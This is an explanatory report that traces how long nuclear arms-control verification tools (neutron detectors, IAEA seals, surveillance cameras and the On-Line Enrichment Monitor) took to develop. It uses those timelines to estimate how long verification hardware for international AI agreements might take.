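# How long arms-control verification technologies took to develop, and what that implies for AI hardware verification

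## Verification technology and how its development time is measured

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an arms-control agreement are complying with it. Monitoring is the information-gathering part, and inspectors or instruments can do it on site or from a distance. A verification system should detect a violation early enough for the other parties to respond. Even an imperfect system can deter violations, since a state that cheats can never be sure of escaping notice, and it lets a compliant state show that it is complying. UNIDIR also notes that the tools available limit how well a system can work.

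Arms-control verification tools include seals, cameras, radiation detectors, seismometers and satellites. How long such tools take to develop now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because states that agreed to limit AI would need equipment that shows what their AI chips are doing. Most of that equipment does not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), expert opinion on how long it would take to build ranges from two years to impossible. Because these estimates differ so widely, it is useful to examine how long earlier technologies took.

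### Where the earlier technologies came from

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sorts nuclear agreements into three types, each with its own verification method.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons (all but ten have) declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their declared layouts and keep the sites under surveillance. Finding undeclared facilities is harder, and the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to do it.

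The second type is treaties limiting weapons, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped or banned certain missiles and bombers. Under some of these treaties, each side watched the other with its own satellites, and presumably its spies. The treaties call satellites and a state's other technical monitoring systems, but not its spies, "national technical means". Other treaties added declarations and on-site inspections, mostly with simple measurements.

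Test bans prohibit nuclear explosions. Sensors, including those at an international network of about 300 stations, pick up the waves and airborne particles from an explosion, and analysts work out where it happened.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type. But all of these systems had weaker predecessors, some of which failed. Safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. This makes a technology harder to date, because the version that worked well may not be the first one deployed.

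### One detector and two kinds of trust

The host is the party whose site or equipment is checked. The inspector, or "monitor" in much of the technical literature, is the party that checks it. Under safeguards, one international agency inspects many hosts. Brotz (2019) points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that in a two-sided treaty each state is host and inspector in turn.

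In both arrangements a single instrument has to satisfy two parties who worry about different things. Certification is the host's assurance that a device is safe to have in its facility and leaks no secrets. Authentication is the inspector's assurance that the device is genuine and reports truthfully. (The second word needs some care. The IAEA uses it for checking that data are valid, while Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, applies it to both the equipment and the data, which is the sense meant here.)

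Even for a neutron detector, one of the simplest pieces of verification equipment, establishing both kinds of trust took some work. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads, but not the SS-25, which had one warhead and travelled in a sealed canister. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

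The solution was to count the fast neutrons coming through the canister wall, since three warheads give off a different pattern from one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and the two governments agreed on procedures on 21 December 1989, two years after they had signed the treaty. A missile passed if a later reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise the host had to open the canister.

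Later treaties reused the detector for another purpose. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, the host could use it to show that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out how each side was to check the equipment.

If the inspector supplied the detector, the host first had to certify it. The host received a specimen of each model and had 30 days to decide whether to permit it. No detector could be brought to a point of entry before then. When the working sets arrived, the host could also partly dismantle those. The sets then stayed in the host's country in the inspector's tamper-proof containers, in a secure room where neither side could access them without the other. On each visit, the inspectors authenticated the detector by looking for signs of tampering and holding a neutron source of known strength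 against it. They accepted it only if its sensitivity was within 15 percent of the laboratory value. If both sides agreed, the host could supply the detectors instead. The inspector then received the specimen, had 30 days to review it, and could partly dismantle a set.

The measurement itself was short. The host's escorts took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile, and the average of these gave a value B. They then took two readings at a point on the object that the inspectors had chosen. Once the host had moved the object away from the missile, it counted as non-nuclear if the average of those two readings was no higher than

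B + 4√B

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts the limit is 140. Random counts scatter by roughly the square root of their average, and the difference between two such two-reading averages scatters by √B. An object with no neutron source in it would therefore exceed the limit by chance only about once in 30,000 tries. An electronic counter could do the sum, but the host had the right to have it checked by hand.

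The detector also could leak little sensitive information, because it measured objects that the host had declared to be non-nuclear. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that when an instrument measures a real warhead, each side wants to be the last to have the device to itself. The host worries that the inspector may have planted something in it, and the inspector worries that the host may have rigged it.

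Their proposed solution is for the host to certify several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. If the host certifies ten copies and secretly doctors five, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of taking home a doctored one. The chance that a doctored copy does the measuring while a clean one goes home is only 28 percent, and no other number of doctored copies would make it higher. The scheme depends on both sides watching the copies continuously, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how it would work in practice.

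Software makes authentication even harder. An inspector can examine a simple circuit by eye or X-ray, but neither method reveals what a programmable chip will do. According to Brotz, authentication must show that a device has every function the parties agreed on and no others. He proposes comparing the output of each design stage with the stage before it, but says many of the tools needed are still research projects or do not exist.

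A verification device can work long before the other side has reason to trust it. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) suggested in *Authentication Procedures* that designers might prefer an older processor to a better new one because it has fewer features to check. They also expected time and cost to rise nonlinearly with the confidence required, and confidence never to reach 100 percent. By 2018, research on authenticating and certifying arms-control equipment had been going on for 30 years, according to *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018).

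### Three ways to check an AI chip

AI hardware verification means using features in AI chips, or devices attached to them, to show what computation was or was not done. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of these specialised chips running for months. An agreement might require developers to test each such model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely. To check compliance, an inspector would have to know which models the chips had trained and run.

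*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification much as safeguards do, into confirming that the declared uses of AI chips are what the developer claims and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Besides human sources such as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, the paper describes three technical approaches.

The first approach relies on features built into the chip. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software, and a chip protected this way could keep a trustworthy log of its activity for confidential analysis. This approach gives the closest view of the computation, but it requires trust in whoever designed and made the chip. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

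A network tap is a separate device, placed on the connections between chips, that copies the data they exchange so that an analyst can look for discrepancies with the declared work. Owners could fit taps to existing machines, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

External sensors such as power meters are further away still, and their readings give an estimate of how much computing a data centre did in total. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that a power meter cannot reveal anything about the inside of the computation. A separate group of chips, in a place that both parties have secured, re-runs samples of the declared work to check the declaration. The declared work then has to add up to the estimated total.

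A power meter is the most like a neutron detector, because it measures one quantity from outside and reveals little. On-chip features are the least like one, because the inspector would have to authenticate a very complex programmable device that the host also wants for its ordinary business. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of these technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected the chip-based and device-based approaches to remain open to evasion until research had advanced substantially.

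### Five milestones

Nobody can say how long a device took without first fixing where the counting starts and stops. Kouzes and colleagues divide the life of a measurement system into design, fabrication, installation and operations. That suits engineers, but it begins when someone has already decided to build, and it has no separate stage for the other side's consent. Five milestones cover the longer course:

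1. First stated concept. Someone puts on record the idea of using this device or method to check an agreement. The underlying physics does not count: physicists were detecting neutrons in the 1930s, long before anyone wanted to check a missile canister with them.
2. Start of funded development. A government, agency or company commits money to building it.
3. First working prototype. One unit makes the intended measurement, if only in a laboratory.
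4. Approval for use. The parties who must rely on the device accept it for real inspections. In a two-sided treaty this takes both certification and authentication, and the later of the two sets the date.
5. Operation at planned scale. As many units as the plan called for are working routinely in the field.

The neutron detector shows how easily figures for development time can change. Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that designed the original in the late 1980s, announced in 2018 that inspectors had used a replacement in Russia for the first time. The old detectors had become so hard to repair that staff were phoning retired suppliers for parts. Sandia's engineers built prototypes of the replacement and ran about 1,000 tests. After lengthy discussions, the Russians examined the new equipment for 30 days.

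The month covers only one formal step in the approval, and the three decades are mostly the working life of the first neutron detector model, so neither figure is the time needed for approval or for developing a detector. Fewer than 24 sets were planned, a tiny number compared with the chips in one AI data centre.

An invented case makes the arithmetic plain. Imagine a sensor that records every opening of a storage vault.

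| Milestone | Year | Years since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| First stated concept | 2000 | – |
| Start of funded development | 2008 | 8 |
| First working prototype | 2011 | 3 |
| Approval for use | 2017 | 6 |
| Operation at planned scale | 2020 | 3 |

The sensor's development time depends on which start and end points are used. The laboratory that built it can truthfully report 3 years, from funding to prototype. A treaty official who wants to know how long after the first grant an inspector could use the sensor will count 9 years. A historian who counts from the first paper until the last vault has its sensor will get 20 years.

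More money and urgency would also shorten some spans more than others. Nobody funded the work for the first eight years, so an earlier grant could have removed most of that wait. More staff might have shortened the six years before approval if that time was spent on testing, but probably not if two governments spent it arguing over access to the vaults.

Concepts for AI hardware verification are already on record, so the most useful measure for a planner is usually the time from funded development to operation at planned scale, which is 12 years in the invented case. The 3-year figure indicates only when a laboratory might have something to demonstrate. Some devices never get past the prototype. These should be recorded as "not reached", with the years spent so far, because omitting them would make verification technology look quicker to develop than it has been.

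## Seals used by nuclear inspectors

IAEA inspectors use seals more than any other piece of equipment. According to the IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*, the agency verified 27,900 in 2021. A seal stays on the host's property for months or years with no inspector present, and the inspector has to be able to trust it afterwards. A device attached to AI chips in another country's data centre would have to meet the same condition.

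### What an intact seal shows

Between visits to a site, inspectors rely on what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge", the assurance that nothing has changed since the last measurement. An inspector closes a container, hatch or cask with a seal and may return years later. If the seal is genuine and undamaged, the inspector can conclude that nobody opened the container and has less need to measure the contents again. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains that inspectors also seal the cameras and other instruments they leave behind. A network tap in a data centre would need similar protection.

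A seal is meant to show an inspector whether someone has opened a container. Unlike a lock, it does not keep people out, but if someone cuts it off, the inspector will find it damaged or missing. To defeat a seal, someone has to open the container and reseal it, with the original seal or a copy, without the inspector noticing. The inspector therefore checks both the seal's identity (whether it is the one originally attached) and its integrity (whether anyone has opened it since).

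An intact seal does not show what was in the container when it was sealed, so inspectors measure the contents first. It also does not show whether someone has breached the container's walls. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) describes the container as no less important than the seal, and container verification as a complex problem that had received too little attention. The problem is difficult partly because the facility, not the IAEA, chooses most storage containers.

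### The metal cap seal

The metal cap seal is a copper and brass device about the size of a coin. Sandia National Laboratories dates its first use by the IAEA to 1966 and describes it as a modified version of a seal used by the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. An inspector uses it as follows:

1. Before applying the seal, the inspector records its number and unique marking. The inside surfaces of the cap and base carry random scratches that identify that seal.
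2. The inspector loops a multistranded wire around the item, secures the ends inside the seal and snaps the cap onto the base.
3. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure for tampering, cuts the wire and fits a new seal.
4. The old seal goes to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff photograph the scratches and compare them with the record.

The seal is small, light and sturdy, and it needs no power. It works only once, and the IAEA uses about 18,000 a year, according to Sandia's overview. The inspector leaves the site before anyone has confirmed that the seal was genuine.

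### The fibre-optic loop seal

The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a bundle of thin optical fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the loop then forms a pattern of bright and dark points unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern immediately and again on the next visit. If the two images match, the seal is genuine and the loop is unbroken.

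The inspector can therefore check a COBRA seal on the spot without removing it. Sandia National Laboratories says the seal costs more than a conventional loop seal, takes longer to fit and is sensitive to radiation. The IAEA was using about 1,200 a year. The overview does not say when the agency approved the seal, but one of the pictures comes from a Sandia report numbered in the 1993 series, so the seal existed by then.

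### VACOSS and EOSS, the electronic seals

Metal and COBRA seals can show that someone opened a container, but not when. Electronic seals record the time. *The Application of Electronic Sealing Systems for Nuclear Material Monitoring* (Stein and Kennepohl, 1978) described an early one, the Variable Coding Seal System (VACOSS), a small, portable and reusable seal that the Jülich Nuclear Research Center in West Germany had developed. Three years later, *VACOSS 3, A versatile and Tamper-Resistant Electronic Sealing System* (Bueker and Arning, 1981) described a new version, developed under an IAEA research contract, that had a fibre-optic loop and could be checked remotely.

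A battery-powered microprocessor inside the seal monitors the fibre loop. Each time someone opens or closes the loop, it stores the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. An inspector connects a reader and copies the record without removing the seal. VACOSS stored up to ten events and ran for 18 months on its batteries.

Turning this into a product took most of the 1980s. *The Series Production Model of the Variable Coding Seal System* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1987) set out specifications for VACOSS-S, a model still in development with German government support. *The Environmental Qualification of the VACOSS-S Seal* (1989), by the same group, reported tests of the seal to military standards.

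In 1998 the IAEA drew up requirements for a better electronic seal. Sandia National Laboratories reproduces the list, which shows how much the agency's expectations had grown. The new seal was to:

- store 1,000 events rather than ten, each with a time stamp and a serial number
- run for more than two years on a battery if read once a day
- take a fibre loop up to 100 metres long
- work from −35 to +75 °C and resist gamma rays and neutrons
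- authenticate all its data with keys of at least 128 bits, preferably in a public-key system.

By 2006 the agency was planning to replace VACOSS with the Electro-Optical Sealing System (EOSS). A German firm, Dr. Neumann Consultants, developed EOSS for the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. It works on the same principle as VACOSS, but its battery lasts three years and it also records any attempt to open its own case. The security-sensitive parts are in an inner compartment, so technicians can change the batteries or repair a connector without gaining access to those parts.

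EOSS authenticates its data with triple-DES, despite the agency's preference for public keys. Triple-DES uses one secret key shared by both ends, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. In a public-key system, the seal signs its records with a private key, and others can check the signatures but can't forge them. This makes it easier for parties who distrust each other to use the same seal, and a log kept by an AI chip would need the same property. But public-key signatures need more computing power, according to Sandia's overview.

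In August 2025 the IAEA reported that a new electronic seal, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had started to replace EOSS and was in use at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" is another word for public-key. If the name describes how the seal works, the IAEA took about 25 years to deploy the public-key cryptography it had said it preferred in 1998.

### Why the metal seal outlasted its rivals

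Although VACOSS seals were reusable and inspectors could check them on the spot, they did not replace metal seals. Sandia National Laboratories puts annual use at about 1,500 VACOSS seals, compared with the 18,000 metal ones.

The two seals suited different jobs. An electronic seal is worth its price on a door or container that people have to open regularly. Many sealed items stay in storage, where a record of openings adds little and a battery that runs down after 18 months creates extra work. Electronic parts also go out of production quickly. In 2016 Smartt, Brotz and colleagues studied how to keep EOSS in use in Germany through reactor operation, shutdown and decommissioning, and looked for possible upgrades. A copper cap has no battery or electronic parts to replace. It also has no software for either side to worry about, so it avoids the hardest part of authentication.

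Habit also mattered. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) says the metal seal had become ingrained in the culture of safeguards. Any replacement had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and be acceptable where the IAEA shares equipment with another inspectorate. The main cost of the old seal was labour in Vienna, which the IAEA evidently tolerated for more than 50 years.

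### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

Like the metal seal, its replacement is simple, but inspectors can now check its identity on site. The Field Verifiable Passive Seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has no battery or electronics. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. The inspector fits it without tools, takes reference photographs and enters its location in a handheld reader. On the next visit, the reader helps the inspector compare the seal with the photographs. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. Inspectors used to note these details by hand.

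The search for a replacement began well before this design. Sandia's 2013 overview mentions research on seals with glass and ceramic bodies, which break into fragments that are hard to reassemble. In 2020 the IAEA invited outside proposals for a new passive loop seal, with a deadline of 27 July, and drew up about 40 requirements. The seal it adopted came instead from an internal project, and Enders and colleagues described development as still under way in 2021.

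By 2022 the IAEA had made a batch of the new seals for pilot use and planned to expand deployment from 2023. In July 2024 it reported that the new seal was "starting to replace" the old one, and a year later it described the replacement as gradual. Sandia and another American laboratory, Savannah River, developed their own ceramic seal to the prototype stage. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Sandia's scientists continued seal research after the IAEA chose its design, while emphasising that the agency was not a customer.

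### From requirement to authorisation

A new seal, like other safeguards equipment, must pass several stages before inspectors may rely on it. The order of these stages varies somewhat between devices, and few of them have both a recorded start and a recorded end.

1. The agency writes a user requirement, such as the lists of 1998 and 2020. For the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, about two years passed between the call for proposals and the first pilot units.
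2. A developer builds a mock-up or prototype. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* gives the example of a small radar that might detect intruders in rooms and equipment cabinets. The agency planned to test a mock-up with Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and to have a proper test system built only if the idea worked and passed a vulnerability review.
3. Laboratories test the equipment against heat, humidity, vibration, shock, electromagnetic interference and radiation. The reports on VACOSS-S suggest about two years from specifications (1987) to environmental test results (1989).
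4. Reviewers examine how easy the device is to use, and independent assessors look for ways to defeat it. Neither review has a recorded duration for any of these seals.
5. Inspectors try the device in working facilities. *The New Design of the VACOSS-S/MIVS Interface System* describes a unit that linked VACOSS to a camera, so that an inspector did not have to be present when seals went on or came off a shipment. A field-evaluation unit ran at a German power reactor in 1990, and only then did the partners agree on the specifications of the production model.
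6. The agency authorises the device for inspections. It may do so provisionally or for a single site.

The laser curtain shows how long the last two stages can overlap. This scanner detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't need to seal every cask there. At the start of 2022 it had provisional authorisation and was installed at the Atucha-1 reactor in Argentina, while tests continued in Belgium and Germany. The IAEA authorised it for use worldwide in 2023, so the provisional period lasted at least a year. At the end of 2024 it was operating at five facilities in four states. According to Sandia's overview, the IAEA gave one radio-linked seal an even narrower approval, accepting it for one specific facility, an American nuclear material store.

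These stages mainly establish that the inspector can trust the device. Hosts consent more readily to a seal than to a warhead detector, because a seal on the outside of a container reveals nothing about the contents. Electronic seals that transmit data are more sensitive. Plant operators were concerned about remote data transmission, and in 2013 Sandia reported that the IAEA did not yet fully accept wireless networking.

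### Independent testing

Vulnerability assessors try to defeat a seal and report how hard it was. They are wary of calling any seal "tamper-proof", because no test could prove it and it is unlikely to be true. A test can only show whether a particular team, with a given amount of time and skill, left traces that an inspector would notice.

The timing of vulnerability assessments is a recurring problem. If assessors see a seal only when its design is final, any weakness they find may force the developer to start again or the agency to accept the risk. Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, recommend putting assessors on the design team from the beginning, an idea they trace to the General Physics Institute in Moscow in 1998. They used this approach to develop an improved adhesive label seal, VOID-3, for the IAEA, but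 concede that it raises costs and delays deployment. The delay is probably worth accepting where a failed test would otherwise mean redesigning a chip.

Designers of other seals also tried to make tampering easier to see. Sandia's overview mentions reflective particles for the body of the COBRA seal, colour-changing inks for adhesive labels and an instrument for checking the wire of the metal seal. Changing a seal's design from time to time also helps, because an adversary has longer to study a design that stays in service. The metal cap seal has been in use for a very long time, although Enders and colleagues note that the IAEA has used it "in various forms".

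### The dates compared

The table gives dates for the five milestones for each seal. "By" marks the earliest year for which there is evidence, so the true date may be earlier. A question mark means no date is available.

| Seal | First stated concept | Start of funded development | First working prototype | Approval for use | Operation at planned scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | ? | ? | ? | By 1966 | By 2006 |
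| COBRA | ? | ? | By 1993 | ? | By 2013 |
| VACOSS | By 1978 | By 1978 | By 1981 | 1989 or later | By 2006 |
| EOSS | By 1998 | ? | By 2006 | By 2016 | ? |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | By 2013 | By 2020 | By 2022 | By 2024 | Not reached by August 2025 |

The last column is the weakest, because annual usage figures do not show how many seals the agency had planned for. The concept date for EOSS is the date of a written requirement, and the concept date for the new passive seal is the date of a general search for a replacement, so neither refers to the particular design.

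VACOSS has the fullest record. At least 11 years passed between the start of its development and the environmental tests of the production model (1978 to 1989). The version built for the IAEA came no more than about three years after the first description, so most of the time went into making a working idea reliable enough to manufacture and deploy. EOSS became the expected successor to VACOSS about eight years after its requirements were written (1998 to 2006). The Field Verifiable Passive Seal began replacing older seals about four years after the call for proposals, or about 11 years after the earlier search began.

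Conditions were favourable because the devices were small, the IAEA was a committed customer, and the hosts had long since agreed to have seals in their facilities. Inspectors of AI hardware could avoid repeating some of this work by trying existing seals on server racks and equipment cabinets. But technicians often open racks to replace faulty parts, so a single-use metal cap would be a poor choice. An electronic seal would need its own trials in a working data centre.

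## Cameras and unattended measuring instruments

A seal works for a container that stays shut, but much nuclear material has to move. Reactor operators lift spent fuel into ponds, and enrichment plants pump uranium gas through pipes continuously. Inspectors can't be there all the time, so the IAEA installs cameras and measuring instruments. Like seals, these devices have to work for months on the host's property.

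### What a safeguards camera has to do

Safeguards cameras take still pictures at intervals. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook, the interval must be short enough for the camera to photograph any moving item at least twice, so that the inspector can see which way it went. If the fastest way to carry a fuel cask across the field of view takes 20 minutes, the camera must take a picture at least every 10 minutes. A trigger can also start the recording, for example when the scene changes, a radiation detector responds or someone opens an electronic seal. Bernd Richter reports in *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives* (2008) that triggers can cut the number of pictures an inspector has to review by a factor of up to 20.

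The host could try to replace the camera, alter its pictures or cut its power. A sealed, tamper-indicating housing shows whether anyone has reached the camera. Data signing attaches to each picture a code calculated from the picture and a secret key, so that any later change is detectable. A battery keeps the camera running during a power cut. But none of this helps if someone holds a photograph in front of the lens, because the camera will sign the false scene. According to the IAEA's handbook, a laser range finder to counter that trick was still under development in 2011.

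### Film cameras and the first video systems

The IAEA had no cameras in its first decade. By early 1976 it had about 60 surveillance systems, largely because the market for home and industrial film-making was growing. The Twin Minolta, based on a Super 8 home-movie camera, was the agency's main system by 1978. It ran on batteries and took pictures at fixed or random intervals. Random timing made it harder to move something undetected between pictures. Later models held 7,200 frames, enough for 100 days at one picture every 20 minutes.

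Film cameras could not digitally sign their pictures, so inspectors relied on the seal on the camera's housing and collected the film themselves, which some had to develop in their hotel bathtubs.

An Austrian company built the IAEA's first video system as early as the agency's second decade (1967–1976). Its tape held 180,000 frames, 25 times as many as the later Minolta, but the system needed a lot of maintenance, and the agency bought only about 30. A Canadian system that recorded on video discs had the same problem, and its users eventually replaced it.

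Film therefore remained the standard until the late 1980s, when it became clear that video would displace it. The IAEA had about 200 Twin Minolta systems to replace. Japan developed one successor, and Sandia developed another, the Modular Integrated Video System (MIVS), which entered routine use in early 1991, at least about 15 years after the IAEA's first video system.

MIVS recorded on black-and-white videotape, so inspectors lost the colour that film had given them. They could link MIVS to a VACOSS seal. Video also created a weak point wherever the signal had to travel along a cable to a recorder. German and American developers worked on protected video links during the same period.

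### The DCM-14 digital camera

Development of the DCM-14, a digital camera module, began in 1993. It turns the signal from an ordinary video camera into a digital picture, which it compresses, signs, encrypts and stores on a memory card. All of this happens inside one sealed housing.

The cables, computers and tape drives outside the housing can then be ordinary commercial products. Altering the pictures in transit invalidates their signatures, and if a computer breaks down, the card still holds a copy. Commercial contractors can repair the outside equipment without an IAEA technician present. A network tap in a data centre could be designed the same way, with a small trusted part that signs data at the point of capture and cheaper, replaceable equipment behind it.

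The module and its camera could run on their battery for 10 days when taking one picture every 10 minutes, but for only one day when taking one every minute. A portable version with a larger set of batteries lasted up to 100 days.

In 1995 the IAEA began a programme to replace its obsolete surveillance equipment. Nuclear Engineering International describes field tests of three digital systems, from France, Germany and the United States. In 1998 the agency chose the DCM-14 as the basis for its future systems. An Australian team examined the module for vulnerabilities, and the IAEA authorised the cameras built around it between 1999 and 2002. Old and new systems ran side by side until about 2005, 12 years after development began.

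### The Next Generation Surveillance System

The IAEA generally wants up to 10 years of service from its equipment. Richter assumes that custom equipment takes at least four or five years to design, test and approve. Work on a successor therefore has to start when the current model is about halfway through its life. The IAEA started the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) in March 2005, with German and American support, only three years after authorising the last of the DCM-14 systems.

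Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes the result. The camera signs its pictures with public-key cryptography, which the EOSS seal lacked, then encrypts them and stores them on its own card. A second unit collects them and keeps another copy, and a third writes them to a pair of mirrored drives. The camera has its own battery, and the other units have backup power. Breaking into the camera housing triggers it to destroy the keys, so an intruder cannot use them to sign false pictures.

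The new camera takes colour pictures as often as once a second, and an electronic seal can trigger it. One camera can record four different views at once and may replace several older ones. The parts that matter for security are in an electronically sealed core, so outside technicians can replace the rest.

According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, the system was in the final stages of development and testing. The agency planned to start replacing DCM-14 cameras in 2012 and finish in 2020. On that schedule, first routine use would come seven years after the project began, and full replacement would come after 15 years. In October 2014, Hadfi reported in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* that more than 1,200 cameras were due for replacement within four to five years. Outdated infrastructure in the plants was one of the main difficulties.

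### Obsolescence as the reason for redevelopment

Each generation of cameras was more secure, but security was seldom the main reason for the change. The IAEA's handbook attributes the moves from film to video to digital mostly to commercial trends, and lists better authentication and encryption among the benefits. Nuclear Engineering International says the industry's shift to cheap digital components "essentially mandated" the move to digital cameras, and gives hopes of better reliability as another reason. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) calls the cameras that the NGSS was replacing simply "obsolete surveillance equipment".

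The DCM-14 module, for example, still worked, but some of the products it depended on were going out of use. Its multi-camera version initially ran on Windows NT 4.0 and stored pictures on digital linear tape. The memory cards were in a format that the designers of the NGSS expected to disappear.

The software that inspectors use to review pictures has aged too. It was originally written for the DCM-14. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, by Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, says that safeguards inspectorates have used it for more than two decades and that it has become increasingly difficult to maintain.

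The IAEA has repeatedly looked for complete off-the-shelf systems, which would avoid much of the development work, but found none that could run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions with enough security. The market for such cameras is very small, so manufacturers have little reason to build them. The agency therefore uses custom equipment made from commercial parts, and has to redesign it when the parts go out of production.

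Keeping a device attached to AI chips up to date would probably be harder, because the NGSS took about seven years to reach the field and chip makers release a new generation every year or two. The NGSS's designers tried to reduce this problem by making its modules separately replaceable and compatible with DCM-14 cameras. Instruments that depend less on the chip, such as power meters, would need fewer redesigns than features built into it.

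### How the On-Line Enrichment Monitor works

Cameras show movement but not what is inside a pipe, so the IAEA uses unattended radiation monitors for that. One of the earliest, installed at a Canadian-designed reactor in 1975, counted spent fuel bundles on their way to the storage pond and worked for years without failure. Instruments that measure uranium enrichment without an inspector present took much longer to develop.

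Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Power reactors generally need a few percent, and weapons need far more. Inspectors used to check the enrichment level by taking samples, which could take three weeks or longer to ship from Iran and analyse.

The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) sits on the outside of a pipe and continuously measures the enrichment of the gas inside. A sodium iodide crystal detects the 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays that uranium-235 emits. The number of gamma rays depends on both the enrichment and the amount of gas in the pipe, according to *OLEM* (2016), a page from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The monitor therefore also measures pressure and temperature, which give the density of the gas.

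For a gas at low pressure, density is proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature. The count rate R is then approximately

R = kEP/T + D

where E is the enrichment, P the pressure, T the absolute temperature and k a constant found by calibration. D is an unwanted extra. As Ely, Guerrero and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability*, point out, uranium deposits inside the pipe emit the same gamma rays as the gas. The enrichment is therefore

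E = (R − D)T/(kP)

The monitor estimates D from the normal changes of pressure in the pipe. When the pressure falls, the gas contributes fewer counts, but the deposits contribute as many as before. Suppose the detector registers 100 counts a second at one pressure and 60 at half that pressure, with temperature and enrichment unchanged. The drop of 40 is half the gas's original contribution, so the gas contributed 80 and the deposits 20. An analyst who ignored the deposits would overestimate the enrichment by a quarter, and would measure 3.5 percent gas as about 4.4 percent. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67 percent, so an error of that size could have led to a false accusation.

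The IAEA puts the components in sealed boxes joined by special tubing and coats them with a paint that shows signs of tampering. A computer in a sealed cabinet calculates the results, stores them and sends them encrypted. The system can run on batteries.

### From Los Alamos to Natanz

The idea was decades old by the time of the Iran deal. In November 1983, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos presented *Development of an enrichment monitor for the Portsmouth GCEP*, a conference paper on a monitor for a planned American centrifuge plant.

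Two later instruments did part of this job. The Continuous Enrichment Monitor showed only whether the gas was low-enriched, while the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor measured its enrichment level. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes how the agency used the second instrument to confirm that the United States had diluted highly enriched uranium from its surplus military stocks. Both instruments needed a radioactive source to measure how much uranium was in the pipe. OLEM used pressure and temperature sensors instead.

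According to NNSA, American laboratories originally developed the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) to monitor an agreement with Russia on diluting highly enriched uranium. Prototypes had undergone a field trial by October 2014 (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014, *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). The IAEA then turned them into more robust equipment with its standard physical and data security (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016, *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*).

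Iran, six other states and the European Union concluded the nuclear deal in July 2015. In August, the IAEA's board authorised the agency to monitor it. By 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect, the IAEA had installed OLEM at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant.

### How much time the deal saved

The IAEA says it accelerated OLEM's development because of the deal. It installed OLEM at Natanz only six months after the agreement, but OLEM was already a tested prototype when the agreement was reached. About 15 months passed between the report of the field trial and the installation. The DCM-14 cameras, by comparison, took between one and four years from selection to authorisation. The deal might therefore have saved a year or two at the end of a process that had begun more than 30 years earlier. Even this estimate is uncertain, because negotiations with Iran were already under way in 2014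 and could have sped up the work before the signing.

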